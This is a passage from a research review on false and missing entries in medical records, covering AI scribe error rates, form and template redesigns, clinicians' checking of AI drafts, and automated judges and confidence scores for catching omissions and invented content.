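In most studies, scribes leave out much more than they make up. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real visits into scripts. Researchers and junior doctors read the scripts aloud to two commercial scribes. The doctors then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them. Omissions made up 83 percent of one product's errors and 54 percent of the other's.

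Biro and colleagues point out that omissions may be the hardest errors for a clinician to notice. A clinician can recognise a wrong drug when reading the draft, but to notice a missing one they have to remember it, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

The largest study of individual sentences is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, who were all affiliated with Tortus AI, a London company that makes an AI scribe. Fox and colleagues report that fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models and found invented content in 1.47 percent. The doctors also found that the notes had left out 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts.

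| Study | What the researchers checked | Invented or added content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences in notes | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 notes on scripted visits | 8% of errors | 69% of errors |
| Draper and colleagues | 56 notes on acted visits | 7.8% of errors | 83.8% of errors |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes on real visits | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |
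| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes on test consultations | 29.3% of findings | 23.1% of findings |

Only the census found more additions than omissions. Its reviewers kept 6.1 percent of the possible errors from the search for omissions, compared with 24.6 percent of those from the search for fabrications. Proving that a name never came up is much easier than proving that a missing fact belonged in the note. Omissions occurred in 15.4 percent of notes, close to the 18 percent that Taylor and colleagues found.

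Like scribes, doctors omit more than they invent, as the study with actors and hidden recorders found. But the causes must differ somewhat, because a scribe has the whole transcript and doesn't forget. Some of a scribe's omissions probably come from compression. Others occur because a microphone records only sound, and Fox and colleagues report that adding video removed almost all omissions in the medication history test.

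### Scribes against human writers

Healthwatch concludes that it is still unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. Palm and colleagues come closest to counting the errors of both directly. They had both Suki's scribe and a physician write a note from each of 97 recordings of real visits in five specialties. Two reviewers from the relevant specialty judged each note without knowing who had written it. They found invented content in 31 percent of the scribe's notes and 20 percent of the physicians' (p = 0.01).

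The researchers had ties to Suki, but the result is more credible because it doesn't flatter Suki's product. The 20 percent is harder to interpret. The physicians had not attended the visits and wrote from the recordings and transcripts, so they didn't have to rely on memory like a doctor finishing notes in the evening. They presumably had no bill to justify either. Only one physician per specialty wrote the notes, so the figure reflects the habits of five people. The team also screened out recordings with very poor sound or personal details that could identify the patient, two of the conditions in which the scribes in the census went wrong.

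The reviewers preferred the scribe's note 47 percent of the time and the physician's 39 percent, even though the scribe's notes contained more invented content. They rated the scribe's notes more thorough (4.22 out of 5, against 3.80) but slightly less accurate (3.98 against 4.13). *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found the same pattern in 18 pairs of notes, each pair covering one appointment. The scribe's notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6, although the clinicians' notes were again slightly more accurate. A busy reader may well prefer a fuller note without noticing that part of it is untrue.

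By contrast, a study for the US Veterans Health Administration found that AI scribes' notes were less thorough than those written by people. Thirty raters scored notes from 11 scribes and 18 human note-takers on five simulated visits, and the scribes' notes scored lower in all five cases (HealthDay, 2026). The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) lists thoroughness among the scribes' worst results.

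Sound quality probably explains some of the disagreement. NEJM Clinician describes how the veterans' study deliberately included accents, background noise and a visit where both people wore masks. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes struggled most with the noise and the masks, but they also scored lower than the human writers when the sound was clear. The human writers may matter as much, because a clinician who has agreed to write a good note for a study will probably write a fuller one than a clinician with patients waiting.

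Notes can score well and still contain unsupported details, as the filmed visits to veterans' clinics showed. In Ontario, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes from six products as good to excellent, though no product's notes were consistently free of errors. The province's auditor general later reported that scribes recommended by the government regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and invented information in tests with two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 52 scribe studies, few of which formally checked accuracy and only four of which were randomised trials.

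### Why the rates can't be subtracted

Berdahl and colleagues could not confirm 61.5 percent of the body systems that emergency doctors recorded as reviewed. Fox and colleagues found a failure in 31.3 percent of scribes' notes. The 30-point difference does not show that scribes are more truthful, because the first figure is a share of body systems and the second is a share of notes.

One figure is a share of body systems and the other is a share of notes, and a note has many chances to contain at least one error. Asgari and colleagues found invented content in 1.47 percent of sentences. If these errors occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would have a 26 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰), and a 40-sentence note would have a 45 percent chance. A vendor could then truthfully report the same scribe's error rate as 1.5 percent of sentences or, if its notes run to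 40 sentences, 45 percent of notes. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult visits, which would lower the share of notes affected.

The studies also judge notes by different rules. Berdahl and colleagues counted "all other systems negative" as a claim about every system the doctor had not named. The reviewers in the census could dismiss a possible error as a documentation convention or as immaterial, so they might have excused the same phrase. The doctors' notes would then have looked far better.

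The evidence behind the counts differs too. Berdahl and colleagues had observers in the room, but a transcript leaves out silent examinations. If researchers judged a doctor's own note by the transcript alone, they would count true findings from those examinations as false. A scribe's note doesn't have this problem, because the scribe had only the recording to work from. The note will lack such a finding unless the doctor says it aloud or types it in.

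Most of the scribe studies checked drafts, which a clinician may correct before they enter the record, while the emergency notes were ones that doctors had already signed. The census also used test consultations without patient records, while the emergency doctors were treating real patients under payment rules that rewarded long notes.

For a fair comparison, clinicians would need to see real patients and write their notes as usual while an AI scribe wrote its own from a recording. Assessors would then need to list every unsupported statement in both notes, without knowing who wrote which, and check the examination findings with someone who had been in the room. The trial with 18 pairs of notes had pairs of this kind, but its assessors scored each note for quality instead.

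## Which form and interface designs reduced false entries?

Hospitals have redesigned their forms in many ways, but few checked whether the entries became more accurate. Most measured note length, the time clinicians spent on notes, or how well clinicians liked the new version. The best results on accuracy come from forms that accepted "unknown" as an answer, or that asked clinicians about a decision they had just made. Even in those cases, the researchers checked the entries against the chart rather than the patient.

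### A form for catheters

A central venous catheter is a tube that staff place in a large, deep vein to give drugs, fluids or blood. To remove one safely, a nurse needs to know whether it has a cuff or runs through a tunnel under the skin. At a children's hospital system in Atlanta, patients' records often lacked this information.

In *User-centered design of central venous access device documentation*, Kandaswamy, Gill and colleagues (2022) had nurses and technicians fill in draft forms for simulated patients while thinking aloud. Some drafts required an answer for every property of the catheter, and testers who were unsure picked wrong options so they could continue. Few researchers have observed required fields producing false entries this directly, although the paper doesn't report how many there were. Many users couldn't easily find the answer, because the person who records a catheter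 often isn't the one who placed it, and staff often threw away the packaging, which names the material, before anyone had finished the form.

The final version had no hard stop and let users answer "unknown". It also had a better search function, because testers had tended to type "CVL" for any catheter and then choose a wrong type from the results. The answers now appear in the catheter's name in the record, where the next nurse will see them. A separate screen shows experts every catheter in the hospital whose details are incomplete, so they can look up what is missing.

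| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts reading the same chart agreed on a property | 71 of 169 (42%) | 149 of 180 (83%) |
| Catheters with a property the experts could not determine | 25 of 47 (53%) | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| Properties that frontline nurses identified correctly | 22 of 72 (31%) | 80 of 93 (86%) |
| Ease of finding the information, out of 100 | 15 | 80 |

These improvements are large, but they mostly show that the record is now clearer. The experts worked from the chart, and nobody examined the catheter. If a nurse had recorded a cuff on a catheter without one, two experts might well have agreed with the record, and the nurses' answers were scored against the experts'. The hospital introduced compulsory training at the same time, and the results don't separate its effect from that of the form or the experts' corrections.

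Still, the experts' screen addresses the problem seen in Pittsburgh, where clinicians left many temporary entries unchanged. In Atlanta, an incomplete entry became a task for someone who could find the answer. Kandaswamy and colleagues concluded that the hospital needed both the easier form and this way of correcting errors, but warned that a smaller hospital may not have the staff for it.

### Deleting the question

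Removing a field is the surest way to stop false entries in it. In October 2017, Hawaii Pacific Health, a group of four hospitals, invited all its employees to nominate anything in the electronic record that was badly designed, unnecessary or "just plain stupid". *Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff* (Ashton, 2018) describes the first year's results.

One nurse who worked with adolescents asked the hospital to remove a row called "cord" from the physical assessment. The row was for a newborn's umbilical cord stump, and the software should have hidden it after 30 days but never did. Another nurse had to click three times whenever she changed a baby's nappy, because the form asked whether the patient was incontinent.

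The field that took the most time was a single click confirming that a nurse or aide had made an hourly round. Managers had added it to check that rounds took place, but staff came to click it by rote, and the clicks did not always match the care given. At 24 seconds per click, the field took about 1,700 hours of nursing time a month, which works out to roughly 255,000 clicks. The hospitals deleted it and told nurses that their usual notes on the care they gave were enough.

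That ended the false entries in the row, but Ashton doesn't report whether the remaining notes became more accurate or whether nurses made as many rounds as before. It was also too early to see any change in how employees felt about their work. The programme does show that a hospital can find a lot to delete by asking its staff. Nurses and physicians made 188 requests, and the hospitals had completed 87 of them by the time Ashton wrote.

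Another 26 turned out to be impossible. For example, nurses wanted to cut items from the form for newly admitted patients, but the hospitals had already pared it down to what regulators or billing rules required. Hospitals can't delete bad questions that outsiders require, so they have to find another way to deal with them.

### Using an answer the hospital already has

Sometimes the hospital can supply the answer itself. In New York, the software could have copied the registration clerk's entry into the state's employment field instead of asking the doctor. Kandaswamy and colleagues suggest scanning catheter barcodes to record the material, so that nurses don't have to remember it.

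Reuse works less well for data collected to answer a different question, such as diagnosis codes. A hospital that wants to know why its doctors prescribe antibiotics could use the codes already attached to each visit instead of adding a field. *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders on accurate tracking* (Oertli, Staub and colleagues, 2024) tested this at 12 walk-in clinics in Tennessee, which began to require an indication for every antibiotic in May 2022.

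In a sample of 644 visits after the change, the required indication matched the diagnosis in the clinician's note in 613 cases (95.2 percent). The diagnosis codes for the same visits matched in 565 (87.7 percent), even though a visit with several codes counted as a match if any of them agreed with the note. Before the change, the codes had matched in 83.3 percent of visits. Judged by the clinicians' notes, asking for the indication produced more accurate data in this sample than reusing the diagnosis codes.

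Oertli and colleagues suspect that the wording of one option discouraged prescribers from choosing it. The list described bronchitis as a condition for which antibiotics are typically not indicated, and bronchitis was one of only two diagnoses for which the new field matched the notes less often than the old codes had (88.9 against 92.3 percent). The difference is small enough to be chance, but when an option's wording implies criticism, people have a reason to choose another one.

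Four visits in the original sample had no recorded indication. Their prescribers had used "favourite" orders saved before the change, and the new requirement didn't apply to those orders.

### What goes on the list

Timmons and colleagues studied a hospital that gave prescribers a list of evidence-based indications for each antibiotic, plus an "other" option with a text box. According to Feather and colleagues, the indication was appropriate in 94.5 percent of orders when the prescriber picked it from the list and in 74.6 percent when the prescriber typed it. But the odds that a listed indication matched the chart were only a quarter of the odds for a typed one. For example, if 90 percent of typed indications had matched, about 69 percent of listed ones would have.

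The list's options could explain both results. They included only good reasons for using the drug, so a prescriber who had another reason and picked the nearest option would have recorded an appropriate but false indication. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because prescribers chose whether to use the list, and those who bother to type a reason may also write more careful notes. Judging the form by its share of appropriate indications would favor the list, even though a hospital would learn more about prescribers' real reasons from the text box.

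The Cleveland Clinic asked prescribers an easier question, which Carlone, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluation of antimicrobial orders with expanded indication for use*. A hard stop across 17 hospitals and 21 emergency departments requires prescribers to say whether the drug is to prevent an infection, treat a suspected one or treat a known organism. If it is for treatment, they must then choose the source of the infection from broad categories such as respiratory or urinary, or select "source unknown" or "other", which opens a text box.

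Pharmacists compared a random sample of 500 of these orders with the charts, and 475 (95 percent) matched. Prescribers chose "source unknown" in about 10 percent of all orders and "other" in 3 percent. About three quarters of the typed answers would have fitted an existing category but were usually more specific, such as naming a chronic lung disease instead of choosing "respiratory". The researchers found no sign that anyone used the text box to get around the hard stop, as the doctors in Sydney had done by typing "fsdf".

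The broad categories account for some of this success. "Respiratory" agrees with a chart that mentions pneumonia, bronchitis or several other illnesses, so a prescriber can choose it truthfully before knowing which one the patient has. The hospital gets less detail in return. (The Chicago hospital did the opposite when it split its urinary option in two, without reporting whether accuracy improved.)

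The sample also left out the orders most likely to be wrong. Carlone and colleagues excluded order sets, which are bundles of ready-made orders, because the software had already selected the source. They excluded the 11,083 orders for preventing infection, for which the form skips the second question. Prescribers could have chosen prevention to avoid that question, and nobody checked how many did.

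A required indication can perform far worse. *Documentation of indications agreement between order entry and clinical notes* reports that the indication on children's antibiotic orders agreed with the notes for 41 percent of ceftriaxone orders and 46 percent of vancomycin orders. The most common reason for vancomycin was sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors must treat before they know which infection caused it. A note written a day later may name the infection and so disagree with the order, even though both were reasonable when written. The Cleveland reviewers avoided this problem by judging each order as of when the prescriber signed it.

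### Starting with the illness

Prescribers normally choose a drug first and enter a reason afterwards, as paperwork, if the software requires one. Garabedian, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems*, tested a prototype that reverses this order. The prescriber first enters the illness or picks it from the patient's list of problems. The software then shows suitable drugs in green, alternatives in yellow and unsuitable ones in red, taking account of allergies, kidney function and insurance, and fills in a recommended dose.

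This design cleverly addresses the problem of effort. Entering the true indication saves the prescriber work because the rest of the order depends on it.

The researchers gave 32 clinicians eight invented patients each. The clinicians treated four with the prototype and four with the commercial software they used at work, in random order. Two pharmacists who didn't know which system had produced each order then checked the orders for errors, such as a wrong dose or a missing second drug.

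| | Prototype | Commercial systems |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a prescribing error | 7 of 128 (5.5%) | 38 of 128 (29.7%) |
| Average time per case | 1.8 minutes | 3.4 and 2.9 minutes |
| Average clicks per case | 19 | 47 and 38 |
| Orders that included the indication | 100% | 61% and 62% |

The last row leaves out a case of gonorrhoea because clinicians could reasonably keep that off the label. The figures are impressive, especially since the clinicians had seen only a two-minute demonstration of the prototype. But the researchers had tailored its drug suggestions to the same invented patients, so it had good suggestions for every case, while the commercial systems had to work for any patient. A finished product would probably do less well than the prototype.

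The trial also measured prescribing errors, not false indications. The case description told the clinicians the patient's illness, and they had nothing to gain by entering a different one. On a real ward, a junior doctor whose consultant wants a particular drug might learn which illness to enter to make that drug appear in green. Prescribers could also still search for a drug directly, and the prototype then made them pick an indication from a list, much like the systems that produced false indications elsewhere.

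Clinicians rated the prototype as much easier to use, but their preferences aren't a reliable guide to what works. Feather and colleagues describe prescribers who had taken part in a trial of ways to reduce unnecessary antibiotics. Whichever method they had tried, they preferred software that suggested alternatives, but asking prescribers for a written justification and comparing them with their peers had worked better in the trial.

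### Taking out the ready-made text

If auto-filled text causes false entries, a template with less of it should produce fewer. *A Prescription for Note Bloat* (Kahn, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) reports the closest test, a trial at four US teaching hospitals. First-year doctors received a lecture on good notes and an optional new template for daily progress notes. The template had an empty box for the physical examination and a checklist of things doctors forget, such as discharge plans. Instead of importing every laboratory result, it prompted doctors to type the pertinent ones.

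The notes shrank by about a quarter, from 361 lines to 265, and the doctors signed them more than an hour earlier in the day. The share of notes that included only relevant results rose from 29 to 63 percent. Senior doctors' average rating of the notes' accuracy rose from 3.8 to 4.1 out of 5.

That last result is weak. The graders were involved in the study and knew which notes came after the change. They agreed poorly with one another (0.14 for the total score, where 1 is perfect agreement). All nine qualities they scored, from accuracy to organisation, rose by 0.3 or 0.4 points, which suggests that they liked the new notes in general more than that they judged accuracy separately. The later notes also came from doctors with about six more months of experience. At the University of Iowa, none of the nine scores improved significantly, even though 79 percent of the later notes used the template.

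The share of notes with a relevant and focused examination rose from 87 to 95 percent, but nobody watched the examinations, and a grader can't tell from the chart whether the doctor did the examination. The new template's prompt for laboratory results also began with a ready-made statement that the doctor had reviewed all of that day's results, and this statement went into the note whether or not it was true.

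Researchers would have to randomly assign doctors a blank or pre-filled examination section, and put observers in the room, to find out whether removing auto-filled normal findings reduces false entries. The study by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the blank version need not take longer. They suspect that tools meant to save time may take more time overall, because they produce bloated notes that are hard to work with the next day. However, in an earlier study they cite, a simplified template made children's doctors finish their notes later.

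In *Reducing Copy and Paste in Progress Notes*, Sridharan and Dungarani describe a note template used at a hospital in Maryland. The template copies forward the previous day's assessment and plan and prompts the doctor to edit them, but it leaves the patient's account and the examination blank each day. Within 30 days, the average copied share of a note fell from 34 to 21 percent.

The study measured copying, not accuracy, but this design could fairly clearly prevent some errors. It would not have carried the words "moves all extremities" from one day to the next in the notes on the paralysed motorcyclist. A doctor who hadn't tested his legs would have had to type the finding again or leave a gap that others could see. The design would do less to prevent the repetition of the sentence about stopping dobutamine, which could easily be in the plan, a section the software would copy every morning.

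Changing a template can also make notes longer. In *Standardization of Emergency Department Clinical Note Templates*, a study of nine emergency departments, a committee replaced six templates with one, which became the default and soon appeared in 82 percent of visits. The average note grew from 7,481 to 7,945 characters. The committee had kept any element that was clinically useful, met a regulatory or quality requirement, or was required for billing, so much of the old text was likely to survive. New billing rules took effect at the same time and may also have added text. The researchers did not assess the quality of the notes.

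*Standardized Neonatal ICU Progress Note Template and Feedback System* goes further and concludes that standard templates reduce inaccurate documentation. Its evidence is a rise in compliance with seven key points, from 35 to 81 percent, after a hospital combined a template with audits, feedback and a teaching manual. But compliance can rise without much gain in accuracy. When the Michigan hospital replaced its paper notes, completeness rose but accuracy improved little.

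### Showing where the text came from

Software can label copied text instead of restricting it. In 2016, the Partnership for Health IT Patient Safety, a US group of health care organisations and software companies, recommended making copied text easy to identify and its origin easy to look up. It also recommended training staff and monitoring how they copy text. These are expert recommendations, not the results of a trial.

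Researchers in San Francisco and Portland have already used software that recorded where each character in a note came from. With such software, a reader of Thursday's note could see the copied dobutamine sentence in grey, with Monday's date and the first doctor's name beside it. The date would help most, because it shows which day "today" referred to. Colour alone would be of little use in the Portland intensive care unit, where half of a typical resident's note is copied. Readers might learn to skip everything in grey, including the patient's past operations.

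Labels could also distinguish unedited auto-filled findings from findings that a clinician typed, so readers would know which sentences the software had written. The labels wouldn't prove that an examination took place, because a doctor can click on a normal finding without examining the patient.

### Blanks and sources in AI drafts

Most of these designs could also work for AI scribes and extraction agents. Reusing existing data has already worked in the Taiwanese handover tool, which displays recorded vital signs directly.

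An extraction agent can also give its evidence for each field. For the CT request, a developer could replace each plain value with three parts:

```
"reason_for_scan": {
  "value":  "Pain, right side, 3 days",
  "quote":  "three days of right-sided pain",
  "status": "found"
},
"pregnancy_status": {
  "value":  null,
  "quote":  null,
  "status": "not mentioned in this letter"
}
```

A simple program can then search the referral letter for each quote and delete any value whose quote isn't there. The screen would show pregnancy status as visibly blank, and a person could phone the patient to ask. As in Atlanta, leaving the field blank helps only if someone who can fill it in sees it.

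In Usman's experiment, GPT-5.5 invented sentiments for the untranscribed calls but no quotes, so this check would have deleted every invented sentiment if it required support from the customer's own words. It has to be that strict because, if any text counted as evidence, the model could have quoted the ticket's high priority to support "frustrated", and the search would have found it.

A quote can also be real and still not support the entry. The scribe that recorded an ECG as done could have linked that entry to the clinician's remark about booking one. A clinician who followed the link would notice the mistake, but a program that only checks whether the quoted words appear in the source would accept it. An agent that copies an outdated sentence from a chart can quote it exactly, so the quote also needs a date.

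Source links don't reveal omissions, which were the majority of errors in most studies of scribes, because the draft has no sentence to attach a link to. To reveal omissions, the software would need to highlight the parts of the conversation that the note doesn't use. A clinician could then see that the patient's answer about allergies was missing from the note.

None of this is evidence that links or blanks reduce false entries in clinics. The scribe studies by Fox, Draper, Taylor, Palm and their colleagues compared products or writers, not the same draft with and without links. A vendor may advertise links to the recording as a feature, but that doesn't establish the product's error rate.

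Software could also flag the entries that a model is unsure about. Doctors already express uncertainty in their free-text notes. AHRQ cites a review that could identify diagnostic uncertainty in records with moderate reliability, partly from question marks and words such as "probably" and "maybe". A closed list of diagnoses removes those words, so a draft that changes "probably pneumonia" to "pneumonia" loses the doctor's uncertainty.

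Software could use a model's own probabilities to flag guesses, provided it reads them before any answer is blocked. In the smoking example, blocking "not documented" raised the probability of "never-smoker" from 6 to 60 percent. Software that used the 60 percent figure would present a guess as more likely than not, whereas software that used the 6 percent figure would leave the field blank.

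## Do a clinician's signature and outside audits catch false entries?

An AI scribe's draft normally enters the record only after a clinician has checked and signed it. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on scribes, found that regulators and professional bodies agree most clearly on this step, although they define it differently. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health wants the clinician to confirm that the text is "true, accurate, and complete". Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI content before it enters the record.

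### What clinicians change before signing

Clinicians correct AI-drafted notes, mostly for medical content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and signed versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40 percent involved a test, procedure or order, 30 percent a symptom, 27 percent a medication and 26 percent a diagnosis. About 12 percent involved terminology, and 7 percent tone or certainty. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Clinicians also deleted symptoms that nothing in the visit supported.

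With those deletions, clinicians removed false entries before signing. But the study sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how many drafts they signed unread, or how many errors they left in the drafts they edited.

Taylor and colleagues obtained the vendor's editing figures for 960 notes in their pilot at the University of California, Davis. Physicians changed 9.0 percent of the words in the median note and left 14.9 percent of notes as the scribe had written them. Leaving a note unchanged doesn't necessarily mean they were careless, since physicians found nothing wrong with 68 percent of the drafts they formally assessed. One physician changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words, while another changed 69.3 percent. Some of this variation depends on specialty, as ear, nose and throat doctors changed about four times as much as family doctors.

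The amount of editing is a poor guide to its value. Correcting "ECG performed" to "ECG booked" changes one word, while a physician who dislikes the scribe's style may rewrite half the note without fixing an error.

In a trial with 248 notes, *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted a median of none, as *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports. They evidently thought the drafts were incomplete more often than wrong. They may have been right, since a microphone cannot hear a silent examination. But clinicians who overlooked invented content would leave the same pattern of edits. (The totals in the report don't reconcile. The drafts plus the additions minus the deletions come to 60,455 words, but the final notes contained 54,140.)

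Some evidence suggests that clinicians read notes before signing them. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes that 164 emergency clinicians wrote with and without an AI scribe. Their median active editing time was 19.2 minutes with the scribe and 18.4 minutes without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Some clinicians use a scribe only for the sections they consider more reliable, according to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. That seems a sensible way to limit the checking, provided they are right about which sections are reliable.

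Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals track how many notes clinicians edit heavily or not at all, as an early warning that vigilance has changed. This takes little extra work because software already collects the figures, but they are ambiguous, since clinicians edit less both when the scribe improves and when they stop reading its notes. If managers set a target for editing, clinicians could meet it by changing one word per note, much as the nurses in Hawaii came to click the hourly-round field by rote.

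### Errors that researchers planted

To find out what reviewers miss, researchers need drafts with known errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes such an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who had also tested two scribes. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it.

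On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous AI-drafted replies to patients, and at least 13 physicians missed each one. Only one physician fixed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts unchanged. Yet 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use.

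The researchers suspected that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, the problem should be worse in a real inbox, where errors are probably rarer than four in 18 drafts and physicians aren't taking part in an experiment.

Unlike the physicians in the experiment, who knew only what was in the message and the file, a clinician signing a scribe's note was at the visit and can remember that the patient has no aspirin allergy. This advantage shrinks if the clinician reviews the note in the evening after seeing 20 other patients. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that clinicians catch most errors when they sign, but its two-thirds figure may not apply to scribes' notes.

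Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant speech recognition errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Those errors are probably easier to spot than a rash invented by a scribe, because speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in their sentence, while the invented rash reads as smoothly as a real one.

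### Noticing what isn't there

Biro and colleagues and *For the record* both warn that omissions may be harder to spot than false statements. To notice an omission, the clinician has to remember what is missing.

The little direct evidence doesn't show that people miss omissions more often than factual errors. In the message experiment, physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison rests on only four drafts, and the physicians could see the patient's message, so they didn't have to rely on memory. The clinicians who added a median of 50 words to their emergency notes also noticed at least some of what was missing.

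The evidence on software is much stronger. Few hospitals can pay people to compare every note with a recording, so vendors and hospitals use LLM judges, language models that check the note against the transcript and report errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether these judges notice omissions. The test used accurate notes on 112 consultations and 495 flawed copies, each with one error. A fact was missing from 293 of the copies and added or changed in the other 202.

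The researchers checked whether a judge scored each flawed copy lower than the accurate note, which guessing would do half the time. Eight simple judge designs succeeded 79 to 94 percent of the time when the copy added or changed a fact, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it omitted one. The judge that the researchers' company, Composo, uses in its product did no better, at 89 and 52 percent. Composo sells evaluation tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

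A hospital doesn't have an accurate version of each note to compare, so the researchers also measured how often the judges flagged single notes:

| Type of judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Accurate notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one score for accuracy and completeness, averaged over eight tries | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Answers yes or no about accuracy and completeness, eight tries | 42.3% | 32.1% |
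| Lists the facts in the transcript, then checks the note for each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Does the listing and checking in one long answer | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no judge seems to catch the most omissions, but it also flags a third of the accurate notes, so a flag is very weak evidence of an omission. Asking a judge more often or rewording its instructions mostly changed how readily it flagged all notes, whether or not they had omissions. The judge became a useful detector only when it had to list the facts before checking them. The single-answer version cost about five cents a note.

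Fox and colleagues say this happens because an omission leaves nothing in the text to point at. They cite *AbsenceBench*, an earlier test in which models found insertions in documents far more reliably than deletions. Inserting a marker wherever text was missing closed much of that gap.

An advantage of forms is that they can show when information is missing. If nothing is written under the heading "Allergies", a reader or a program can see the gap, which would be invisible in flowing prose. But a form loses this advantage if it forces the scribe to write something under the heading, because an invented allergy hides the gap.

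How the software combines its findings also affects how many omissions it catches. The listing judge checked about 38 facts per note. One missing fact lowers the share of facts present by less than three percentage points, so an average hardly distinguishes a good note from one that omits a drug allergy. When Fox and colleagues flagged any note that lacked a fact graded critical, they caught 20.6 percent of notes with omissions, compared with 7.6 percent using the average at the same rate of false alarms. Completion rates have the same weakness as the average because they count every field equally.

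Even the better judges miss most omissions. Suppose a clinic writes 1,000 notes and 18 percent have an omission, the rate physicians reported in the Davis pilot. The single-answer judge would catch about 66 of the 180 notes with omissions and miss 114. It would also wrongly flag about 51 of the other 820, so somebody would have to check 117 notes to find the 66 with omissions.

The judge could do worse in practice, because its 6.2 percent false alarm rate depended on its giving nearly every accurate note a perfect score. The researchers flagged any note that scored lower. When they applied the same rule to real scribes' notes from their census, it flagged 44 percent of the notes in which their reviewers had found no error. A hospital would need to reset the threshold using its own notes. Both better judges also nearly always missed cases where a fact was missing from its proper section but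 still appeared in another. The single-answer judge caught four of 57 such cases.

Other researchers use software to point out information that may be missing from a summary, and a clinician then decides whether it belongs. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that suggested ten omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed the 250 suggestions. Both accepted 71, and only one accepted another 70, so even experts can disagree about whether something belonged in the summary.

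*CARE* (2026) reports a small trial in which three clinicians reviewed medical summaries with and without a tool that flags omissions. All three found more omissions themselves when they had the flags. On average, they agreed with only about half of the flags, and the tool alone found 57 percent of the omissions. The trial's main measure counted an omission as found if the tool had flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag, so some improvement on that measure was guaranteed.

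### A score for each field

An extraction agent's output is easier to check than a note because it consists of separate fields. A system can score how likely each field is to be right, so that a person can check only the doubtful ones. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) found their checking model's own probabilities too overconfident and noisy to use for these scores. Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities at all.

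Their method, CONSTRUCT, instead asks a second model to check the form five times with different instructions. Some checks score the whole form and some score each field. Others first list the fields that look wrong, and each listed field gets 0.1 while the rest get 0.9. The software then averages the results. Goh and Mueller found that a model tends to overlook mistakes in certain fields when asked only about the whole form, and that having to score every field makes it look at each one. Fox and colleagues similarly got better results by making a judge check facts one at a time.

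In the paper's example, an invoice dated February 12, 2024, is for $1,530.00. The model extracted the impossible date February 31 and a total of $1,530.50, but got the vendor and currency right:

| Field | Extracted value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Brightstone Manufacturing | 0.99 |
| Invoice date | 2024-02-31 | 0.03 |
| Total amount | 1530.50 | 0.16 |
| Currency | USD | 0.98 |

The average of these four scores is 0.54, which doesn't make the two errors obvious. CONSTRUCT partly relies on the harmonic mean, which drops sharply if even one score is low. For these scores it would be 4 ÷ (1/0.99 + 1/0.03 + 1/0.16 + 1/0.98), or about 0.10. The software combined a harmonic mean with other scores and gave the whole form 0.18.

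Goh and Mueller report that, on four sets of documents, their method detected errors in the outputs of models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 better than existing techniques did. They have a commercial interest in this result because both work at Cleanlab, and finance and insurance companies already use the method. They also made the benchmark, although they have released it and the code.

None of the documents described is a medical chart. The method should help catch an invented "never-smoker" entry, because the checking model is instructed to penalise claims it cannot verify. Like other checks against the source document, it would probably miss an outdated "dobutamine stopped" entry. If the form has no option such as "unknown", a low score can alert a reviewer that the smoking status is doubtful but doesn't provide a truthful value to enter.

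### What each kind of audit lets through

Outside auditors usually check whether every field is filled, whether the chart is internally consistent, or whether it matches independent evidence such as a recording. The table applies each check to errors described earlier in this reference.

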